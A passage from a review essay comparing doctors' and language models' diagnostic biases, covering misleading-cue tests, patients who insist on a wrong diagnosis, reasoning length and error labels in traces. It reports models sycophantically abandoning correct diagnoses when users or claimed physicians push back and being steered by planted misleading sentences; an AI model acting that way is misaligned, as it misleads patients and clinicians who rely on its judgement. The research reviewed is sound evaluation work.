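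The score depends on a panel of experts' answers. Usually, the panel's most popular rating earns full credit, and other ratings earn credit in proportion to their popularity. Suppose an item describes the man with chest pain, proposes reflux, and adds that an antacid relieved the pain. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, these ratings earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave models 750 such items from ten question sets. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the published study, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5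 Pro 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The models, especially those trained to reason, gave too many ratings at the ends of the scale. McCoy and colleagues call this "striking overconfidence" and say that models fail to recognise when new information should change nothing.

The test rewards agreement with a panel that may be wrong. In the chest-pain example, 0 is a defensible answer because antacids can relieve heart pain too, yet it earns only half credit. Defenders can reply that many clinical judgements have no answer key and that experienced doctors are the best standard available. But this standard favours attending physicians, who trained similarly to the panel and may share its mistakes.

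The scoring also makes the extreme ratings hard to interpret. When experts disagree, moderate ratings often earn partial credit, while a +2 or −2 may earn nothing. So a model might lose points because it uses the scale differently from doctors, even if it would change the diagnosis in the same cases.

Overreacting to new findings also differs from overconfidence and is closer to the opposite of anchoring. The test provides evidence that models weigh uncertain findings differently from experts, but it can't show how often the models are wrong when their confidence is high, so it shouldn't count as a replication of the calibration studies.

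### Is it the same failure as in doctors?

Confidence barely fell when the questions got harder, both for Meyer's internists and for the gastroenterology models. The evidence for general overconfidence is in one way stronger for the models, because Naderi's team used a whole exam, while Meyer's result came mostly from cases chosen to be hard. But 138 of the exam's 300 questions came with images that the models didn't see. The missing images may have lowered the models' accuracy, although a well-calibrated model would also have been less confident without them.

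Models and doctors may still be overconfident for different reasons. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence did, so part of its problem was that its stated confidence left out usable information. Researchers have no comparable second measurement for the doctors in Meyer's study, so they can't tell whether those doctors had doubts they didn't report or had no doubts at all.

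Confidence may also do harm differently in doctors and models. A confident doctor may skip the test that would have corrected her. In Boie's study, the model rated its confidence in response to a separate request after it had answered, so the rating can't have caused the error and could only do harm later, by persuading someone to trust the answer.

It is easier to correct the average confidence of doctors and models than to get them to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If a model always gives 90% and is right 70% of the time, subtracting 20 points corrects the average, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because every diagnosis still gets the same confidence. Feedback seems to have shifted the confidence of Kuhn's trainees in a similarly uniform way.

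A closer comparison would be to give models Meyer's staged cases and have them provide a diagnosis, rate their confidence and request any further tests at each stage. If models, like doctors, requested fewer tests when they were more confident, including when they were wrong, they would share more with doctors than a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Zhang's system chose its own tests, but the team used the system's confidence measures to predict errors, not to explain which tests it ordered.

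## Are models swayed by misleading cues, and does longer reasoning protect them?

A patient's own guess at the diagnosis is weak evidence, and a doctor's memory of a similar case last week is hardly evidence at all, so neither should often change a diagnosis. To test whether such cues sway a language model, researchers give it the same case with and without the cue and compare the answers, as Al Essa's team did with students. Extra errors are stronger evidence that the cue swayed the model if they match the diagnosis it suggests, because any odd sentence might slightly increase a model's errors.

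### Sentences that name a wrong answer

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, BiasMedQA, in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They added a misleading sentence to 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, using seven kinds of sentence, each named after a cognitive bias. For recency bias, they told the model that it had recently diagnosed a similar patient with a disease that was one of the wrong options. For false consensus, they told it that most of its colleagues favoured a wrong option.

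All six models became less accurate. GPT-4, the best of them, got 72.7% of the original questions right and lost about 5 percentage points on average. The false-consensus sentence reduced accuracy the most, by 14 points for GPT-4 and from 49.7% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5.

The labels are misleading, though. A doctor with recency bias has seen the earlier patient, whereas the model only read that it had. For confirmation bias, the model read that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer, but it was given no evidence to seek or favour. All seven sentences mention a wrong option, so the test mainly measures how readily a model follows a suggestion. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

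*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used the same questions to compare Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with versions of them that write a reasoning trace. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen, but it didn't consistently prevent the biases. It made Llama more vulnerable to some of them, with an odds ratio of 0.5 for recency bias.

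Even if the recency sentence lowers a model's accuracy more when it reasons, the model can still get more of the misleading questions right than it would without reasoning. Suppose Llama gets 70% of the original questions right without reasoning, and the recency sentence halves its odds of a correct answer, which lowers its accuracy to 54%. With reasoning, it would start at about 90%. If the 0.5 means that the sentence cuts the odds to a quarter instead of a half when the model reasons, its accuracy would fall to about 70%, a drop of 20 points compared with 16 without reasoning.

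Warnings helped these models, although teaching doctors about biases has mostly failed to improve their diagnoses. In Schmidgall's study, a short warning raised accuracy on the misleading questions by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models. In the comparison of reasoning versions, examples of biased answers helped considerably more than an instruction to avoid bias. But the models had an easier task than doctors do, because the misleading sentence was in the prompt for them to disregard, while a doctor has to notice a bias in her own thinking.

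Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues tested similar cues on ten models with 400 radiology questions, half of which included images. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that a confident, expert-sounding statement lowered average accuracy on the text questions from 84.8% to 63.7%. A prominent but misleading fact, which the team called an anchoring cue, lowered it only to 80.4%. On the questions with images, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 14.6% with the expert-sounding statement and to 19.9% with the anchoring cue. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so these lower scores suggest that the cues steered the models towards particular wrong answers. Reasoning models were more accurate overall, and the cues lowered their accuracy less on the image questions.

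### Doctors and models on the same tests

Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision Making*, gave ChatGPT the cases from five published experiments designed to mislead 265 Dutch residents. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested ten cognitive biases, each with two versions of a vignette that contained the same clinical facts. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer as 500 imaginary clinicians and compared the results with those of earlier studies of real clinicians. The table combines results from both projects and takes the surgery figures from Petrova (2025), *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*.

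| Cue | Effect on doctors | Effect on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding or disruptive patient behaviour in the case | Accuracy fell 12% | Accuracy fell 21% |
| Similar-looking case seen beforehand | Accuracy fell 15% | None |
| Lung surgery described by survival or by death rates | 34-point difference in recommending it | 63-point difference |

GPT-4 was more sensitive than the residents to misleading details in the case, though their overall accuracy was similar. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 9%, so GPT-4, the stronger model, was no more resistant to them. This is some evidence that wide knowledge doesn't prevent the error, but the team would have needed to check separately whether GPT-4 knew the findings that distinguish the diseases.

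The look-alike case had no effect on ChatGPT, which is further reason to doubt the labels in BiasMedQA. GPT-4 lost about 5 points on BiasMedQA when the prompt included a sentence saying that it had diagnosed a similar patient with a disease that was the wrong answer to the question. If a real earlier case doesn't sway the model but a sentence about one does, the sentence probably works as a suggestion. The two studies used different questions, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

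The surgery result probably overstates how much more biased GPT-4 is than doctors. Answering as 500 imaginary clinicians, GPT-4 recommended the operation in 75% of its answers when the vignette gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave death rates. A change of wording sways only some real doctors, because their training and opinions differ. But all the imaginary clinicians were the same model, so a cue just strong enough to change its answer once may change it nearly every time.

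Wang and Redelmeier also found that the order of information had a large effect. When the vignette began with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis. When the same vignette began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease, it did so only 26% of the time. But GPT-4 almost never neglected how common a disease was when it interpreted a screening test, whereas doctors often neglect this. Wording had no effect on Gemini in the surgery case, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to doctors'.

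Researchers write these vignettes to provoke a bias, so the vignettes show that it can occur but not how often it does in practice. Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan make this point in an editorial summarised in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*. They add that similar biases in people and models may have different causes.

### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Patients increasingly bring their own diagnoses to chatbots, so misleading suggestions are a realistic problem. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had six older models interview simulated patients in three rounds and then choose a diagnosis. Some of the patients favoured a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever supported it. Accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with these patients than with ordinary ones. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%, and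 GPT-3.5 from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Zuo and colleagues point out that more than a third of every model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is weak evidence of conformity, because a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is more convincing evidence, but the biased patients also described their symptoms differently, so the models may have had a less clear account.

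A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most models. So the transcript usually contained the necessary information. The improvement could have come from o1-mini's reasoning, its greater medical ability, or the fact that it hadn't taken part in the conversation. The team would also have needed to give the transcript to a fresh copy of the original model to separate these possibilities.

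Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, avoided the problem of the changed symptoms by giving nine models a complete case and asking for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then repeated a belief about the diagnosis over three turns without adding any medical information. Across three kinds of wrong belief, the models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative.

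Gemma-3-27B accepted a disease the researchers had invented in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative instead, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so it often switched to a third disease. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because many cases were hard enough that the first diagnosis was probably wrong.

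### Questions designed to trigger a habit

A misleading cue can also come from the case itself. The Einstellung effect is the tendency to apply a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests for it with 100 questions called mARC. In one, a lethargic man on blood thinners has an invented condition that has left him with no brain. Blood thinners usually make doctors worry about bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o recommended reversing the drugs because of a possible brain haemorrhage. The correct option was to ask for more history.

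In early 2025, the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. A year later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reported that several strong reasoning models had reached the physicians' level, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring highest at 75%. Reasoning models also did better than comparable models without reasoning. But o1 was a reasoning model too and scored below the physicians, so writing a trace wasn't enough by itself.

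*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested many smaller models on the same questions. Llama-3.2-1B scored 7.3%, below the 23.0% expected from random guessing, so the familiar wrong answers seem to have misled it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.7%.

Shidara's team also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%, while the physicians averaged 36% correct. This comparison favours the model because the researchers chose the questions based only on the physicians' mistakes.

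Still, mARC is good evidence against the claim that language models are inherently stuck in familiar patterns, but weaker evidence that they are more flexible than doctors. Only five physicians took the test, and the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from 55% to 75%. The questions had also been public since early 2025, so some newer models may have seen them in training.

### Does thinking for longer help?

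Doctors might also avoid errors by reconsidering their first impression. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 pictures of skin conditions. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group spent the same time on a crossword. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

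The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the others. Part of this gap existed from the start, when the groups scored 46.0% and 40.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points with reflection and fell by 2.1 points without it, so the benefit was about six points, smaller than the eleven-point gap in final scores.

Reflection didn't significantly change the students' confidence or calibration. On the harder pictures, those who had reflected were right 22.7% of the time but rated their confidence at 59.3%, which made them about as overconfident as the students who had done the crossword. Reflection's clearest advantage in accuracy was on the easier pictures.

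The experiment shows that a structured comparison of diagnoses can help, but not that slower diagnosis is generally better. Trials that only told doctors to be thorough or quick mostly found no difference in accuracy. Comparing fast and slow diagnoses is even less informative when doctors choose how long to spend, because they spend longer on hard cases and get more of them wrong. Comparisons of long and short reasoning traces have the same problem.

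With models, experimenters can vary the amount of reasoning on the same cases. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, did this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. They showed each model notes from a fictional clinician whose list of diagnoses omitted the correct one. Without reasoning, GPT-5 was 10.4 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its own list when it saw these notes. At higher reasoning settings, the drop was only 1.7 to 4.4 points. Qwen3's drop also shrank, from 11.7 points to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop was 1.6 to 4.9 points, with no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro's was close to zero at both low and high settings.

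Lopez and colleagues then had a clinician argue with the models, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. This reveals a disadvantage of longer reasoning.

| GPT-5 | Gave up a right diagnosis after a wrong argument | Corrected a wrong diagnosis after a right argument |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| With more reasoning | 6.2% | 26.3% |

Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. It may have been harder to correct partly because the cases it still got wrong were more difficult. Even so, a doctor who was right would have failed to change its wrong answer about three times in four.

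*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, a follow-up to Wang and Redelmeier's work, found a similar trade-off. It tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its answers varied little from one run to the next. A model that always recommends surgery will show no effect of wording, even if it has weighed the evidence poorly. Four biases, including hindsight bias, persisted across the models. The models' answers differed significantly from those of 2,507 physicians in all ten scenarios.

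A reasoning trace doesn't guarantee resistance either. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which users made false medical claims to five openly available models. When users challenged a correct answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in most often (14.1% of the time) and GPT-OSS-120B least often (0.4%), though both are reasoning models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that small reasoning models gradually commit to a user's wrong suggestion as they write their traces, so further reasoning may sometimes strengthen the suggestion's influence.

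### Anchored or merely deferential?

Most of these experiments don't test for anchoring. A model that drops a correct diagnosis because the patient objects gives its own early assessment too little weight, which is almost the reverse of anchoring.

Several results look more like deference than anchoring. In Ping's trials, the odds that a model would abandon a correct answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Manoranjan's team included a patient who expressed mild doubt but named no disease. This patient changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one, even though doubt alone gives a model no alternative diagnosis to anchor on.

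Models also differ in what persuades them. In Lopez's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when a clinician asserted a plausible wrong one without explanation, and 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons (45.7%) than when the clinician gave none (16.5%). Claude's behaviour fits deference to a clinician's authority, while GPT-5 seems to have been persuaded by bad arguments.

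The timing of a suggestion could help distinguish anchoring from deference, but the evidence is mixed. Ping and colleagues found that models accepted a false claim 2.8 times as often when it came after their answer as when it came with the question. Anchoring should instead make the early claim more influential. But the two rates aren't fully comparable, because the later challenges included only cases the model had first answered correctly. SycEval, an earlier study, found more compliance when the claim came first.

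A better experiment would vary the timing and source of a suggestion separately, then add evidence against it. In the chest-pain case, the suggestion of reflux could come at the beginning or end of the history, from the patient, a cardiologist or an unnamed source. A second troponin test would then come back high. An anchored model would keep reflux as its diagnosis more often when the suggestion came early, whoever made it. A deferential model would accept reflux more often from the cardiologist than from the patient, and would change its answer if the cardiologist did.

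Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) came closest to this design in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using general-knowledge questions. They attributed the same false claim to different sources and found that four recent models followed it more often when the source seemed more reliable. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The results differed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer.

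Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to a user's claim as evidence, and that a desire for approval isn't needed to explain this. The comparison between the user and the grader is limited evidence for that conclusion, because the instructions always said that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed any incentive to please the user. But simple deference to whoever is asking doesn't easily explain the results for different sources.

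Their results also show why an experiment needs correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test with only false claims from users would have counted Opus 5's resistance as a strength and missed that it also resisted good advice.

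## What errors do reviewers find in model traces, and do they predict wrong answers?

Experiments with misleading cues compare a model's answers and can ignore its reasoning. A hospital auditor will usually have only one answer and the reasoning that came with it. Several teams have labelled errors in such reasoning, often with the names researchers use for doctors' biases. The labels can be failure signatures only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Most of the teams can't test this because they read only the reasoning behind wrong answers.

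### GPT-4 on real cancer notes

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) labelled every response, including the correct ones. They gave GPT-4 the notes of real cancer patients and told it to reason step by step before answering. Some questions asked for facts from the note, some for a conclusion that also required medical knowledge, and some for advice on what to do next.

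Two reviewers first read 150 responses and marked where each one departed from sound clinical reasoning. They sorted these errors into a three-tier taxonomy. The top tier separates comprehension errors, such as misunderstanding the question, from reasoning errors. The second divides reasoning errors into false associations, where a step is wrong, and missing steps. The third has nine specific labels, including anchoring bias, confirmation bias and premature closure. The team applied the taxonomy to 600 responses about 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer, then to 822 responses about 24 patients with prostate cancer. For the prostate cases, they removed the doctor's assessment and plan from the notes.

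GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its responses, and 85.4% of the errors were reasoning errors. Agreement between the reviewers (kappa) was at least 0.85 in every tier. The exact error rate is uncertain because the paper's counts don't match its rates or each other. The team reports errors in 27.4% of the first 600 responses, which would be about 164 responses, but gives the count as 129 in one place and 120 in another. They may have averaged the reviewers' separate verdicts for the rate and used the agreed verdicts for the counts. The newsletter AI-Rx cites a 2026 version in *npj Digital Medicine* and also gives the overall rate as 23%.

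A kappa of 0.85 is very high for this kind of work. When Zwaan's team asked doctors to name the biases in a colleague's reasoning, kappa never exceeded 0.044. Kenaston's reviewers had an easier task, because they answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the text and had examples to guide them. Their agreement shows that they applied the questions in the same way, but not that the questions identify the biases they are named after.

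For premature closure, Kenaston's question is "Did the model lack sufficient evidence when reaching an appropriate answer?" Like the definition for doctors, it involves too little evidence, but it leaves out the diagnosis and the alternatives that the doctors' definition also depends on. Read literally, the question covers appropriate answers that are poorly supported, so GPT-4 could get the label for giving the correct stage of a cancer without citing the scan. The question wouldn't clearly apply if GPT-4 jumped to the wrong stage without considering another.

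### When the question is wrong

Reviewers who study a model's wrong answers first need to check that the answers are wrong. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, did this for OpenAI's o1, which got 1,210 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set right. They traced the other 63 questions to the websites that first published them. Fourteen depended on a figure that MedQA had left out, and another 12 were ambiguous ones that the websites had since corrected. Flawed questions therefore accounted for 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%).

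One question described a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur who had difficulty breathing while feeding. The official answer was a missing piece of chromosome 22, but the description didn't rule out exposure to alcohol in the womb. The website later added that the baby had muscle spasms when someone took her blood pressure, a classic sign of the chromosome disorder. If a model had chosen alcohol, a reviewer with only the original question and the official answer might have labeled the error as anchoring on the murmur.

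o1 didn't point out the problem in any of the 26 flawed questions. GPT-5.2, which the team tested later, noticed it in six.

Other error analyses probably include flawed questions too. Moëll's team also used MedQA and marked DeepSeek R1's answers against the dataset's answer key. If flawed questions were as common among R1's errors as among o1's, about three of R1's seven wrong answers would not be failures of reasoning.

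A model can also lose marks for following a different standard from the one used to grade it. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* examined 76 wrong answers that GPT-5 gave on a Chinese radiation oncology exam. In 43.4% of them, GPT-5 followed international guidelines that conflict with Chinese ones, and in another 21.1% it cited data from outside China. The remaining 35.5% involved invented facts or faulty logic. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of advice on kidney disease, counted 52 defects in models' reasoning. In 19 of them, the model applied stricter safety thresholds than the study did, which can be defensible caution.

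This problem gets worse as models improve. Better models make fewer real errors, but the flawed questions stay in the test, so they account for a larger share of the models' wrong answers.

### Reviewers rarely find premature closure

Liu's team sorted o1's remaining 37 errors into four categories. Eleven came from misjudging which findings mattered. In a man with lung cancer, for example, o1 gave too much weight to his asbestos exposure and too little to his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking. Another eleven were errors in treatment decisions, nine were in diagnostic reasoning, and six concerned ethics or statistics.

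Only one of the 37 was premature closure, which the team defined much as researchers define it for doctors. In that case, a man with erectile dysfunction was taking antidepressants and had risk factors for vascular disease, and o1 settled on an explanation without considering a test that could have clarified the cause. When the team gave the same 37 questions to three other models, they found one case of premature closure in GPT-4.5 and three each in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

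Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for doctors training in internal medicine. They asked each question three times in the fast "Instant" mode and three times in the slower "Thinking" mode. Of the 579 answers from each mode, 30 were wrong in Instant and 16 in Thinking. Two reviewers compared the model's explanation for each wrong answer with the exam board's explanation and chose the label that best described where the model first went wrong. Agreement between the reviewers was 0.782 (kappa). The most common labels were misreading the question and availability bias.

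| Study | What counted as premature closure | How often reviewers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Kenaston and colleagues | Reaching an appropriate answer with too little evidence | Less than 10% of errors on breast and pancreatic cancer notes |
| Liu and colleagues | Settling quickly on a diagnosis or plan without exploring alternatives enough | 1 of o1's 37 errors |
| Diyasena and colleagues | Accepting a plausible diagnosis before considering all the relevant evidence | 3 of GPT-5.2's 46 errors, all on one question |

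These numbers look surprisingly low, since premature closure was the most common single cause of error in Graber's study of doctors. The main reason is probably that an exam question supplies all the evidence at once, which gives a model little opportunity to stop early, whereas Graber's doctors could have ordered another test or asked another question. When Feng's team revealed cases one finding at a time, models often answered too soon, so the low numbers don't show that models avoid premature closure.

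Anchoring also accounts for only one of R1's seven errors in the table of error types by Moëll's team, although they describe it as a key finding across multiple cases. In that one case, a three-week-old baby was vomiting bile. R1's trace eventually settled on the correct cause, an abnormally developed pancreas, but R1 then gave a blocked duodenum as its answer. The reviewers attributed the error to anchoring on the duodenum, although by their own account the trace had moved on from it. They also criticised the trace both for considering too few alternatives and for overthinking.

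Most of R1's seven errors weren't diagnostic errors. In four, it identified the patient's condition correctly but chose the wrong next step. Another was on a question about the chemistry of an enzyme.

### Do the labelled errors go with bad advice?

The best evidence on whether reasoning errors predict wrong answers comes from Kenaston's team, which studied 487 of GPT-4's recommendations for the prostate cancer patients. Clinicians rated each recommendation from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (accurate and acceptable in practice) and compared it with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres. Recommendations with reasoning errors got markedly lower ratings and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and "stark omission" (ignoring relevant information) were especially common among the potentially harmful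 recommendations.

The association between reasoning errors and low ratings is real, but the method creates part of it. The two lowest ratings are for inaccurate recommendations, and a reviewer who reads an inaccurate recommendation will nearly always find a faulty step in the reasoning.

The share of good recommendations that also contained a labelled error would be more informative. If it were small, the labels would be a useful warning. But in Zwaan's review of Dutch hospital records, 63% of the patients without a diagnostic error had a fault in their records, and a similar share here would give an auditor many false alarms. Kenaston and colleagues read the responses needed to calculate this share, but they don't report it.

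The association is also less certain than it would be with 487 independent recommendations, because they concern only 24 patients and one confusing note could have produced several bad recommendations. The clinicians who rated them were "blinded", but the paper doesn't specify what the team withheld from them, so they may have marked a recommendation down because its explanation looked poor. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

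The other teams' reviews can't show whether errors in a trace predict wrong answers. Liu's coders and Moëll's clinician knew every answer they were explaining was wrong. Diyasena's reviewers didn't know which mode had produced an explanation, but they had the official answer in front of them. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* also applied its labels, such as neglecting negative test results, only to wrong diagnoses. Hindsight bias could have affected all of these reviewers. Moëll's team also looked at some of R1's correct answers and judged the reasoning sound, but they knew those answers were right.

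### Are long traces a warning sign?

Length is easier to study than bias because a program can measure it in every trace without knowing the correct answer. In Moëll's study, R1's traces averaged 8,118 characters when the answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The team proposes 5,000 characters as a practical upper limit for trusting an answer.

Assuming the lengths in each group were normally distributed, their averages and standard deviations suggest that the threshold would flag roughly five of the seven wrong answers and roughly 24 of the 93 right ones. Slightly under a fifth of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 7% of all answers. Length would therefore help an auditor decide what to read first.

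The 5,000-character threshold wouldn't work for other models. On Liu's 37 difficult questions, o3-mini wrote an average of 1,319 characters and R1 wrote 11,055. The threshold would flag few of o3-mini's answers, although half of all its answers were wrong. It would probably flag most of R1's.

Long traces may also just reflect hard questions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* by having 95 models do each of 87 tasks twice, once giving only an answer and once reasoning step by step first. The tasks used real clinical text and included extracting information from records and classifying diseases. Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the models. Strong models usually had modest losses, with GPT-4o falling from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100.

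For four of the models, the team then grouped the test items by trace length and compared each model's scores with and without reasoning on the same items. With reasoning, GPT-4o lost roughly 5% of its score on the items with the shortest traces and roughly 15% on those with the longest. The scores without reasoning fell much less as traces got longer, so item difficulty alone doesn't explain the growing loss. But many of the tasks involved finding or coding information, where reasoning may help less than it does in diagnosis.

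Even if long traces are more often wrong, the length may not cause the errors. Liu's team has some experimental evidence from a small model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret, and strengthened the features that were most active around words typical of reasoning. At the stronger of two settings, the average trace on MedQA grew from 1,682 to 2,912 tokens, but accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 58.9%, when it should have fallen if length itself caused errors.

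Liu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between trace length and accuracy across individual questions. This conflicts with Moëll's result, although both teams used MedQA and related models. Moëll's result rests on only seven errors, so it may be partly due to chance. It's also possible that a strong model fails mostly on questions where it produces long traces, whereas a small model that gets over 40% of questions wrong also makes many errors without producing long traces.

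GPT-5.2's Thinking mode, which reasons for longer, made about half as many errors as its other mode, the opposite of Moëll's result. Extra reasoning can still do harm in a particular case. On a question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts, Thinking identified the correct mechanism, rejected it as "too trivial" and reached a wrong answer through further reasoning in two of three attempts. To use trace length as a sign of error, an auditor would have to compare each trace with others from the same model, in the same mode and on similar cases.

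Wu's team tested another measure that a program can calculate, which is how much of the patient's note the trace mentions:

coverage = medical concepts in both the note and the trace / medical concepts in the note

When coverage was higher, models scored higher and reasoning lowered their scores less. This result fits the reviewers' frequent complaint that models ignore relevant findings, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the reasoning. However, coverage treats every finding as equally important, so a trace about the man with chest pain could mention every item in his record and still conclude that he had reflux.

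The team also found that numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count were more common in traces that led to wrong answers than in those that led to right ones. The team seems to have pooled different tasks for this comparison, so the difference may exist only because tasks involving numbers are harder.

### Perfect scores for written reasoning

R-IDEA, the ten-point score for doctors' notes, measures the quality of the written reasoning, so a low score might be a sign of a wrong answer. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 20 teaching cases. Two physicians scored 80 of the model's responses, and the team compared the scores with earlier results from GPT-4 and doctors.

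| Who wrote the response | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) |

o1-preview almost always wrote everything that the score rewards, but a score can identify errors only if it varies. Suppose 12 of the 80 responses had a wrong diagnosis, and both imperfect scores were among them. An auditor who checked every imperfect response would find two errors and miss ten. The AUROC would be only 0.58, and this is the best result possible with those numbers.

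Brodeur's own data suggest that a response can get a perfect score despite serious omissions. For the first stage of 18 cases, the team measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses o1-preview listed. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor should always consider. The median was 92%, but in about a quarter of the cases the model listed 62% or fewer. If these responses were among the 80 that the physicians scored, as seems likely from the numbers, some with perfect scores must have left out more than a third of the dangerous conditions. o1-preview's lists were not significantly more complete than those of GPT-4 or the doctors, although a sample of 18 cases could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference.

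o1 still did better than two attending physicians when the team tested its full version on 76 real emergency patients, using only the information available at triage. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. But a score that is nearly always perfect wouldn't help a doctor find the third of cases that o1 got wrong.

A wrong answer with fluent reasoning is the most dangerous result for an auditor, because a reviewer is likely to approve it. R1's response to a man with a suddenly painful leg comes close to this. The trace correctly identified a blocked blood supply, listed his irregular heartbeat as a risk factor, graded the severity and stressed the urgency, so most of it would impress a reader who didn't know the correct answer. But R1 then recommended surgery and left out heparin, the blood thinner that should have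 come first.

If an auditor only wants to know whether a patient's diagnosis is correct, faulty reasoning behind a right answer is a false alarm. It may still be a useful warning about the model, since the same faulty step could lead to a wrong answer in another patient. Kenaston and colleagues give this as a main reason for looking beyond accuracy, but they don't report how many of GPT-4's faulty responses reached the right answer.

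In R1's answer about the vomiting baby, the trace reached the right diagnosis but the final answer was wrong, so the case fits neither description. For this reason, Moëll's team recommends showing clinicians both the trace and the answer. Checking that the two match would have caught the error without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

### Do the labels describe the text or the model?

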